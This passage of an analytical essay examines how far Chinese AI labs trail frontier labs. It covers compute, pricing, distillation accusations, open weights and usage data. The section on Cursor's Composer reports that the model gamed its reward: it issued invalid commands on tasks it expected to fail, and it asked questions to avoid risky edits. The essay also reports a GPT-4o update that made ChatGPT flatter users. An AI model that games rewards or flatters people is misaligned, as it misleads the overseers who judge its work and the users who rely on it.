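Moonshot used its savings to build a much larger model. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, open-weight developers advanced quickly in post-training while most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters. K3 has 2.8 trillion. Because 104 billion of them are active, each training token takes more than twice as much compute as in V4 Pro. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts the improvement in "overall scaling efficiency" over K2 at about 2.5×. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount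 of training compute. The figure reflects the combined effect of the new attention design, the sparser experts, and better training methods and data.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model, released in October, as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute", used for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. In Moonshot's own test on Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 65.7 percent, compared with 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot therefore improved on K3 by using more compute on an existing design. Efficient software made this affordable but did not remove the need for the extra compute.

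### Why a low price is weak evidence of low cost

Chinese models are usually cheap to use, which many people take as proof that they are cheap to build and run, but the most careful comparison gives a mixed result. CAISI looked for American models that were about as good as V4 Pro on public benchmarks and did not cost much more per token, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini qualified. Across seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, and it was cheaper on five. CAISI compared costs only on tasks both models solved.

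| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

The result varies so much between tasks because V4 Pro costs more than twice as much for new text, but only about a fifth as much for text it has already processed. Its price therefore compares well when an agent repeatedly refers back to the same files. The comparison also shows that OpenAI could sell a model of roughly V4 Pro's ability at a similar price.

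Prices can change much faster than costs. Gordon reported that by late July, V4 Pro's output price was about $0.87, a quarter of the price in CAISI's table less than three months earlier. DeepSeek may have improved its serving software in that time, but probably not fourfold. If it cut all its prices by the same factor, V4 Pro would have become cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on all seven benchmarks without any change in the model.

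Prices are also a poor guide when comparing Chinese models with each other. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens at release, about 17 times V4 Pro's July price, although it uses only about twice as many parameters per token. Running the whole Artificial Analysis index on K3 cost $2,437. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek with R1, did not price K3 as a discount substitute. K3 was still much cheaper per token than Claude Fable, which cost $50 per million output tokens.

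Gordon gives several reasons why Chinese labs charge less. They accept low margins to win customers, electricity is cheaper in much of China, and some of their models can run on cheaper domestic chips. American developers also set prices that help pay for their research. A low price may therefore reflect lower expenses or lower margins, as well as better engineering.

For open-weight models, the prices that independent hosting companies charge are a better guide to running costs, because these companies have no research spending to recover and must compete with each other. But even an accurate running cost would be little help in estimating the compute used for experiments and training, which the predicted lag depends on.

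### Are the Chinese labs more efficient than the leaders?

The best evidence that labs with few chips train efficiently is the size of their training runs. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, and by the formula its run took under 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly matched Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. Labs with few chips also have a strong reason to economise. Grace Shao, an analyst whom Gordon interviewed, says they are so short of compute, money and staff that many use all three cautiously.

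However, Grok 4 is a weak benchmark for efficiency. xAI has trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by more than its compute would predict, so a lab can be more efficient than xAI without being more efficient than the leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their models' sizes, training compute and methods mostly secret, so published figures can't settle how efficient they are.

The known model sizes do not suggest that the Chinese models are unusually compact. scaling01 cites Michael Truell, head of the coding company Cursor, as saying that Opus and GPT models were similar in size to Cursor's own 1.5-trillion-parameter model. scaling01 takes this to mean Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and notes estimates of around 3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. K3 would then be larger than Opus 4.8, which it beats on some benchmarks, and about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which is stronger overall. These figures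 are for total parameters. The number of active parameters matters more for compute, but it is unknown for the American models.

The number of tokens a model needs to reach an answer matters as much as the compute it uses per token. The compute needed to produce an answer is roughly 2 × active parameters × tokens processed, so a model that uses half the compute per token but writes twice as many tokens saves no compute. scaling01 finds that K3 generally reasons less efficiently than the American models. DeepSeek attributes V4 Pro's strong reasoning results to longer reasoning, and says V4 Flash can match V4 Pro on reasoning tasks when it has more tokens to think with.

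CAISI's results may also show V4 Pro using extra tokens. On the benchmark where V4 Pro cost 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, it would have written about 1.8 times as many tokens if output accounted for nearly all the cost. The ratio would be lower if V4 Pro's more expensive input accounted for much of the difference. V4 Pro was cheaper on other benchmarks, so it does not waste tokens on every kind of task. But extra tokens also make reinforcement learning more expensive, which reduces the savings in post-training.

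Moonshot's rate of improvement does not look exceptional either. K2 came out in July 2025 and K3 a year later, so the 2.5× gain took about twelve months. That is slightly below the low end of even the older estimates of progress across the field, which is 2.8× a year. The comparison is a little unfair to Moonshot, because its figure covers only the compute used in training, while some estimates for the field include post-training. Still, it gives no reason to think Moonshot is improving its methods faster than the leaders.

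The lag formula shows how much a real efficiency advantage would shorten the lag. With a 30-fold compute shortfall, training compute growing 5× a year and methods improving 10× a year, the predicted lag is 10.4 months. If Moonshot's methods were 2.5 times as efficient as the leaders', the lag would fall to 7.6 months, near the long end of the measured range. Explaining a three-month lag would take an 11-fold efficiency advantage.

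Efficient engineering is therefore necessary for building models like V4 and K3 on limited hardware, but the evidence does not show that it gives Chinese labs a large advantage over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Any advantage they have may not last, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the methods behind it.

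## Checking what comes from rivals' models and published methods

A lab behind the frontier can reproduce the leaders' discoveries for less than the leaders spent making them. It can also train on the outputs of the leaders' models, or use the weights and methods that other labs publish.

### Why following costs less than leading

Once a frontier lab releases a new kind of model, its rivals know it can be built and can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Within seven months of its debut, a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design had built a rival called RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and took roughly half the compute to train.

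Reasoning models spread in much the same way. Several labs had their own within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that o1 took ten times as much, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

Spending figures give a rough idea of how much followers save. A lab that could skip every experiment might match OpenAI's final training runs with about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget. No lab comes close to that, but MiniMax and Z.ai spent larger shares of their R&D compute budgets on final runs than OpenAI did (22.6 and 12.3 percent, against 9.6), so each dollar bought them 2.4 and 1.3 times as much final training. At those shares, a lab with 30 times less R&D compute than OpenAI would have 13 to 23 times less for final runs. The real saving may be larger, because a follower's experiments are also more likely to succeed, which spending shares don't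 measure.

A lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

### Answers, reasoning and grades

Distillation gives a follower material to train on, as well as the knowledge that something is possible. In the original sense of the term, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. Researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that commercial services don't reveal enough for a rival to do this. People now use the term mostly for training on text that a stronger model wrote.

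The teacher model's text can be finished answers, which pass on facts, formats and style but not how the teacher reached those answers. It can also include the teacher's reasoning, so the student learns intermediate steps it can use on new problems. Alternatively, a lab can have the teacher grade the student's attempts. The grades identify the better attempts, but the student still has to generate them all, which takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning.

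*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training a model on answers with training it on other models' reasoning. The students were copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, and the teachers were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student scored 3 percent after training on questions and answers and 52 to 55 percent after training on the teachers' reasoning. On the harder MATH set, it scored 11 percent after training on answers and 12 to 16 percent after training on reasoning. Before either kind of training, the model scored about 1 percent on each set, so much of the gain on GSM8K may have come from learning to work through a problem at all.

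A student model that already reasons well has less to gain from distillation. In *DistillGuard* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 68.4 percent on a maths test before distillation from a larger Qwen model and 67.8 percent after. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the training examples, the score fell to 31.4 percent, so training on answers alone can damage a skill the student already has. The teacher was only twice the student's size and came from the same family, so this is a weak test of what a student could learn from a frontier model.

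Narrow skills transfer best from one model to another. *PassNet* (2026) tested models on writing compiler passes, small programs that rewrite an AI model's calculations so they run faster. Qwen3-30B scored 0.139 on the paper's measure, while frontier models reached 0.410. After training on 3,899 records of Claude Sonnet 4.6 doing such tasks, the Qwen model scored 0.371, closing 86 percent of the gap.

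DeepSeek tested broader skills when it distilled R1 into Qwen models, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch compares the results by size.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
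| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests. An analyst who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate what distillation saves. Epoch also warns that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse in general, especially on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

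A stronger teacher does not always improve the student more. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a method in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher rates them token by token. Two strong teachers each lowered the score of a 9-billion-parameter student. After the researchers trained the student on 1,110 demonstrations from the stronger teacher, that teacher's ratings raised the score by 0.84 points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.76 to 2.54. By contrast, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that in training on written reasoning, when one teacher is much better than another, its advantage usually outweighs any difficulty the student has in following it.

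### How many months distillation could save

These student models are far smaller than Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the experiments don't directly measure what a near-frontier lab gains. Epoch's best guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation lets a lab get close to broad frontier ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so distillation contributed at most a sixfold saving.

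In the lag formula, a threefold saving would reduce a 30-fold shortfall to 10-fold, and a fivefold saving would reduce it to sixfold. If training compute grows 5× and methods improve 10× a year, the predicted lag falls from 10.4 months to 7.1 with the threefold saving, or 5.5 with the fivefold saving. Both are within the measured range of three to eight months.

The net advantage is probably smaller, because leading labs distil too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier labs routinely use their own models to train cheaper versions. They can also distil from their unreleased models, which rivals can't use.

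### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' capabilities (Taipei Times, 2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale, in breach of its terms. Yusuf Mahmood's congressional testimony in April lists Google and xAI among the companies that have made similar accusations. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

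Anthropic's figures are the most specific. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives these totals:

| Lab | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |

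For comparison, Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion tokens of examples at the training stage where such data is used. Lambert thinks the combined total for Moonshot and MiniMax could "meaningfully improve" post-training, but that DeepSeek's use would have had a negligible effect. He may be understating DeepSeek's gain a little, since it needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into Qwen. But that took over five times as many examples as DeepSeek got from Claude, and some of its requests to Claude had narrower aims, such as grading answers or rewording politically sensitive ones.

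Generating the outputs used for distillation takes relatively little compute, although Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. If Claude had as many active parameters as Kimi K3, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10²² operations, less than 1 percent of what DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. The research that made Claude's outputs worth copying is more valuable than that compute. MiniMax seems to have particularly wanted the newest model's outputs. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release.

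The US government went further than the companies. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused entities based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He was fairly cautious about the results, claiming, in ASIS International's summary, that distillation could yield products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

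In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of their distillation campaigns, which is weak evidence because the amount of data a lab collected doesn't show how much its model learned from it.

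Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile with release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1, so its outputs could only have gone into later versions. The advisory also states that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and disabled access worldwide after the Commerce Department imposed restrictions on June 12. Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, little more than five weeks after Fable 5's public release, which left little time to collect the data and train on it. Lambert concludes in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. The agencies may have evidence they haven't published.

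### How much weight distillation deserves

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation from November 17, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In an early case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. The researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. The documents establish that distillation is common in China, but cases like this one don't show how much it contributed to the flagship models.

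Reuters also reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments. A US official familiar with the talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told the US-China Commission that it was uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit distillation.

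The way labs now train their best models counts against the "main reason" claim. Lambert argues that distilled examples are most useful for starting a model off in a new domain, such as research-level physics. The model then goes through a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which it has to learn from its own attempts. As that stage grows, distilled examples account for a smaller share of the model's performance. Moonshot's latest improvement fits this account, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise finds frontier outputs very helpful for starting off reasoning but "far from being the primary driver of progress for Chinese labs."

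The best test of how much a lab depends on rivals' models would be to cut off its access to them. American defences reportedly delayed Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which suggests that the outputs matter to at least one lab. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing them would be a temporary setback, and that independent labs would suffer most because large technology companies have more data of their own. By the lag formula, a lab that lost a threefold saving would fall about 3.4 months further behind, a serious setback, though it would still be improving.

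### Building on each other's weights and methods

The digital loop depends on sharing among the trailing labs. The models they have built on each other's weights have mostly been small. Examples include the Qwen and Llama versions distilled from R1, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, cited by Luong, that ByteDance fine-tuned to caption videos. But DeepSeek and Moonshot pretrained their own flagship models.

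Moonshot and DeepSeek now use each other's methods in their flagship models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses DeepSeek's latent attention, and DeepSeek V4 uses the Muon optimiser, which Moonshot had already tried at large scale. Each lab therefore needed fewer experiments of its own. This is the best evidence for the digital loop, and it doesn't depend on anyone outside the labs downloading their models.

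Open models can also replace closed ones as teachers. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start post-training. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs this way. Lambert notes that the best teacher is often a smaller, less obvious model than the strongest one available, so trailing labs may be able to get much of what they need from each other.

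### What downloads and derivatives show

Between November 8 and December 8, 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face were Chinese. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download the same model many times, while a company may download it once and serve millions of people. They are an even poorer guide to whether the next model will be better.

The figure of 100,000 Qwen derivatives has a similar problem. Luong's count for the most downloaded models covers fine-tuned versions and adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), but also merges of existing models, fine-tunes of earlier fine-tunes, and quantised copies, which store the same model in fewer bits. Quantising makes a model cheaper to run but adds no new capabilities. On the other hand, the count includes only uploaded models, so it misses those that companies adapt and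 keep private.

Developers' work on Qwen derivatives can improve the next Qwen only if Alibaba gets something back from it, such as a training method, a dataset or a fault report. Luong gives no example of a derivative that improved its parent model, and a higher count of derivatives would not show that this happens. The figures do show that developers find Qwen easy to adapt, which helps explain why small specialised models are spreading.

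The claim that 80 percent of US startups use Chinese models is weaker still. Luong attributes it to one partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave it as a "rough estimate," so it can't support a precise market share. There is better evidence that some American companies use these models. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers are building products on Chinese open models. Lohn says one reason is that companies can run open models on their own servers and avoid sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. When they do this, the Chinese lab that made the model doesn't receive the data either.

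### Who gains most from publishing

Epoch objects that leaders can read the same papers, and this is right for any single method that helps both sides equally. But trailing labs that share their results can still gain more than the leader, because the leader already has so many of its own.

Suppose three labs each have a thirtieth of the leader's compute for experiments. Working alone, each faces a 30-to-1 disadvantage. If they publish everything and never repeat one another's work, each can draw on three labs' worth of results. The leader can draw on 33, including its own 30, so the ratio falls to 11 to 1. If the saving from sharing applied to all R&D compute, the predicted lag would drop from 10.4 months to 7.4. Adding a threefold saving from distillation would cut it to about 4 months, leaving nothing to be explained by deployment data.

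These are favourable assumptions. Labs repeat experiments and leave details out of their papers, and each still has to pay for its own final training run. Some leading labs also learn from each other when researchers change jobs. Still, the calculation shows that openness could shorten the lag considerably without any user feedback.

The benefit also depends on labs continuing to publish. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. If DeepSeek and Moonshot did the same, the other trailing labs would lose a large part of the results they can use, while the leader in this example would lose less than a tenth.

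## Checking whether chatbot and coding usage improves the model

Any benefit from deployment data should be easiest to find in chatbots and coding tools, because requests and answers are already digital, users often react within minutes, and the company can give the same users a retrained model the next day. Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, has published unusually detailed results from training on live use.

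### From a user's reaction to a new model

The company logs each request, the model's response and what the user did next. It removes records that are useless or off-limits under its privacy terms, then turns the user's behaviour into a reward, a number that is higher for better responses. Training makes responses with high rewards more likely. Before a full release, the company runs the new version on fixed tests and may also run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one.

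Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

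0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25 percent, so the model learns to show nothing when p is lower. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's length and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because it estimates how a small change to that version would affect the reward. Cursor therefore has to release each update before it can collect data for the next one. A full round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

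The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. Nearly all the improvement came from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That makes the editor less distracting, but it doesn't show that the model became better at writing code.

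### What live use added to Composer

Composer is Cursor's model for longer jobs that involve reading and editing files and running commands. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that users are much harder to simulate than computers, so Cursor added training on real sessions in early 2026.

Each round uses billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts their reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and checks the result on its own tests for signs that the model has become worse. The process takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day. An A/B test on Composer 1.5 gave these results:

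| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stayed in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These product improvements are useful but small. If 80 percent of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative gain of 2.28 percent would raise the figure to about 82 percent. The changes were measured over the whole test, so multiplying them by the number of five-hour rounds in a year would be wrong.

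The gains are small partly because users' reactions are a noisy measure of quality. In a simulation, Cursor can have the model attempt the same task several times and compare the attempts, but a user normally sees only one. The user may also reject good code because the request was unclear, or accept bad code without noticing the fault. Cursor therefore needs large batches of data to make progress.

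The model can also learn to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Under another version of the reward, Composer could avoid a penalty by not writing code, so it began asking questions to put off risky edits.

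Chatbots have the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

### Gains that did not need live users

Composer 2, released in March 2026, improved far more than its predecessor had from live training. Cursor built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on a dataset of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning in simulated sessions.

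| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 47.9 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 65.9 | 73.7 |

Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 depends a good deal on how the models are tested. Cursor ran all the models in its own software, which Composer 2 had trained with and Kimi had not. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, less than a point below Composer 2's. Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, which is Cursor's own test.

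Even so, real use helped Cursor decide what to train for. It chose training tasks to match the most common kinds of work, and drew CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions. The median CursorBench task involves changing 181 lines of code and has a 390-character description, compared with 7 to 10 lines and at least 1,185 characters on two public benchmarks. A lab doesn't need millions of customers to learn this much about real work, because it can learn it from its own staff.

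Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model built on the same Kimi base as Composer 2 and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it well enough to pass the program's existing tests. The tests supply the reward, so these tasks don't require user feedback.

A much larger experiment with usage data followed in July. SpaceXAI and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 together. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* says they used trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including real interactions between developers and agents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company's own chart showed the model outperforming Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Neither company has published a version trained without the Cursor data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from usage.

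The later Grok models at least show that plentiful coding data and many chips don't guarantee the lead. Grok 4.6 was still about six months behind the frontier when it came out in August. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports a score of 46.3 percent for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.0, compared with 51.8 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gap was 20 points. But the partnership began only in April 2026, so this is an early test. Grok 4.7 also had a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run than Grok 4.6, and either could explain its improvement.

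### Open weights break the loop

Whether usage data feeds Luong's digital loop depends on who runs the model. A closed model's developer normally runs the service and can keep the records its terms allow. An open-weight model may run in several places.

| Where the model runs | Who can normally record its use |
|---|---|
| The developer's own app or paid service | the developer |
| Another company's cloud service | that company, and the maker of any app built on it |
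| A customer's own servers | the customer |

Composer shows how this can work against the original developer. Moonshot paid to pretrain Kimi K2.5, but Cursor received programmers' reactions to Composer. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) puts the price at $60 billion. Cursor (2026) said the deal would give it access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips. An open Chinese model thus helped an American company collect usage data that a lab with far more compute than Moonshot can now use.

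Moonshot did get something in return, because Cursor published its training methods in a technical report. But every lab can read that report, and it doesn't contain the users' code or their reactions to particular answers.

Independent hosting companies now handle a lot of traffic. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that one of them, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March. These companies, rather than the labs whose models they run, can record that traffic. A host could agree to share data with the lab if its customers allowed it, but the licence for downloading the weights doesn't normally require the host to do so.

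### Who has the users

Luong's figure of 93 percent for American models comes from *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND by Wang and Siler-Evans. They counted visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese services. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese share rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months, but it fell to about 7 percent by August. American sites therefore had roughly 13 times as many visits as Chinese ones that month.

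The count leaves out phone apps, requests that software sends directly to a model, and models running on users' own machines. Wang and Siler-Evans think it probably understates Chinese use, because people can download many of the leading Chinese models. But leaving out downloaded models matters less for judging who receives training data, because developers don't normally receive data from those models.

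More recent figures show users moving between American companies rather than to Chinese ones. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* gives these shares of visits, as measured by the analytics company Similarweb:

| Chatbot | A year earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77.6% | 53.7% |
| Gemini | 7.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude | 1.4% | nearly 8% |
| DeepSeek | 6% | 4% |
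| Grok | about 3% | about 3% |

The four American chatbots in the table had about 91 percent of visits in 2026. ChatGPT's share looks larger when apps are counted. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts it at over 81 percent of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September.

Developers' choices look very different on OpenRouter, a service that passes their requests to many models. CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster, cited a February count of 5.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 2.7 trillion for American ones. Shah (2025), in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, reported a lower share two months earlier. That figure describes only OpenRouter traffic, despite the article's title, and many large customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenRouter may also send a request for a Chinese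 model to an independent host, and then the lab that trained the model doesn't see the request.

Web traffic is a poor guide to who has the best model. In 2025 DeepSeek's website had about four times as many visits as Claude's, yet Claude was becoming the leading coding agent. Wang and Siler-Evans note that about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from its developer service, which website visits don't include. Those coding customers may have given Anthropic better training data than casual chats would have, or they may have come because its models were already better at code.

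A company also can't train on all of its usage data. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* promises not to train on customers' data if they turn on Privacy Mode, but says the company may use their code, prompts and editing actions if they leave it off. JetBrains, which also makes coding tools, explains that anonymous statistics show which features people use but not how the AI performs on real tasks. To learn that, it needs detailed records such as prompts and edit histories, which are the data a business with valuable code has most reason to withhold.

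### When more users stop helping

Economists have studied a similar loop in search engines, which use people's searches and clicks to improve their results. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) studied search engines that changed how long they stored users' searches. They found little evidence that shorter storage made results less accurate. This suggests that old records add little when an engine has plenty of new ones, but it doesn't show that an engine could work as well without any user data.

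In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues compared a small search engine, Cliqz, with much larger ones. Cliqz did about as well on popular searches, for which it had enough data. The differences in quality came from less common searches.

The same is probably true of coding tools. A problem that comes up once in a million requests would appear 400 times a day at the volume Tab handled in 2025, but only four times a day on a service with a hundredth of the traffic. Both services would quickly learn to handle common requests, but the smaller one would take much longer to learn from rare failures.

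Even for common requests, each extra user adds less than the last, because random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of observations. Halving the error takes four times as much data. ChatGPT's website gets about 13 times as many visits as DeepSeek's. If their users gave equally informative feedback, DeepSeek's estimates over the same period would have about 3.6 times as much random error. DeepSeek could match ChatGPT's precision by collecting data for 13 times as long.

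Collecting reactions slowly is a problem because they must come from a recent version of the model. If Cursor spent its full five hours collecting data, a service with a thirteenth of the traffic would need 65 hours to collect the same amount, which is still practical. A service with a hundredth of the traffic would need three weeks, so it would have to update less often, use smaller and noisier batches, or train on reactions to an older model.

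*Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes learning across users, where one customer's data improves the product for others, from learning about a particular customer. A coding tool can do both, for example by learning to avoid a common bug and by learning one company's conventions. Knowledge of a single company can make its staff reluctant to switch tools, but it does little to improve the general ability that the lag measures.

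### Whether the leader or the follower gains

Usage data favours the leading labs, though probably not by much. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own services, have more users than any independent Chinese lab, and have more chips to serve them. When Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, it lost potential feedback as well as revenue. The training method gives the leaders no lasting advantage. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the documentation for an open-source training toolkit, explains how to set up a loop like Cursor's, although a lab that copies it still needs users.

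Nobody has measured how much compute the leaders' extra usage data is worth. With training compute growing 5× a year and methods improving 10× a year, the data would add 2.1 months to the predicted lag if it were worth doubling the leader's compute, and about nine days if it were worth 10 percent more compute. Cursor's published gains from live training don't justify assuming the larger figure.

Some of the benefit of chatbot and coding usage may not appear in the measured lag. Live use is well suited to improving things that most benchmarks miss, such as when the model asks a question or how long it makes someone wait. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. A trailing lab could therefore close the gap on tests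 and still have a less useful product.

The balance is different for Chinese companies with large services, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which can learn from customers in China whom American labs don't serve. They get that data from running popular services rather than from releasing model weights. Usage data makes it slightly harder to explain how independent labs such as Moonshot and DeepSeek stay close to the frontier.

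## Tracing how factories, warehouses and robots produce training data

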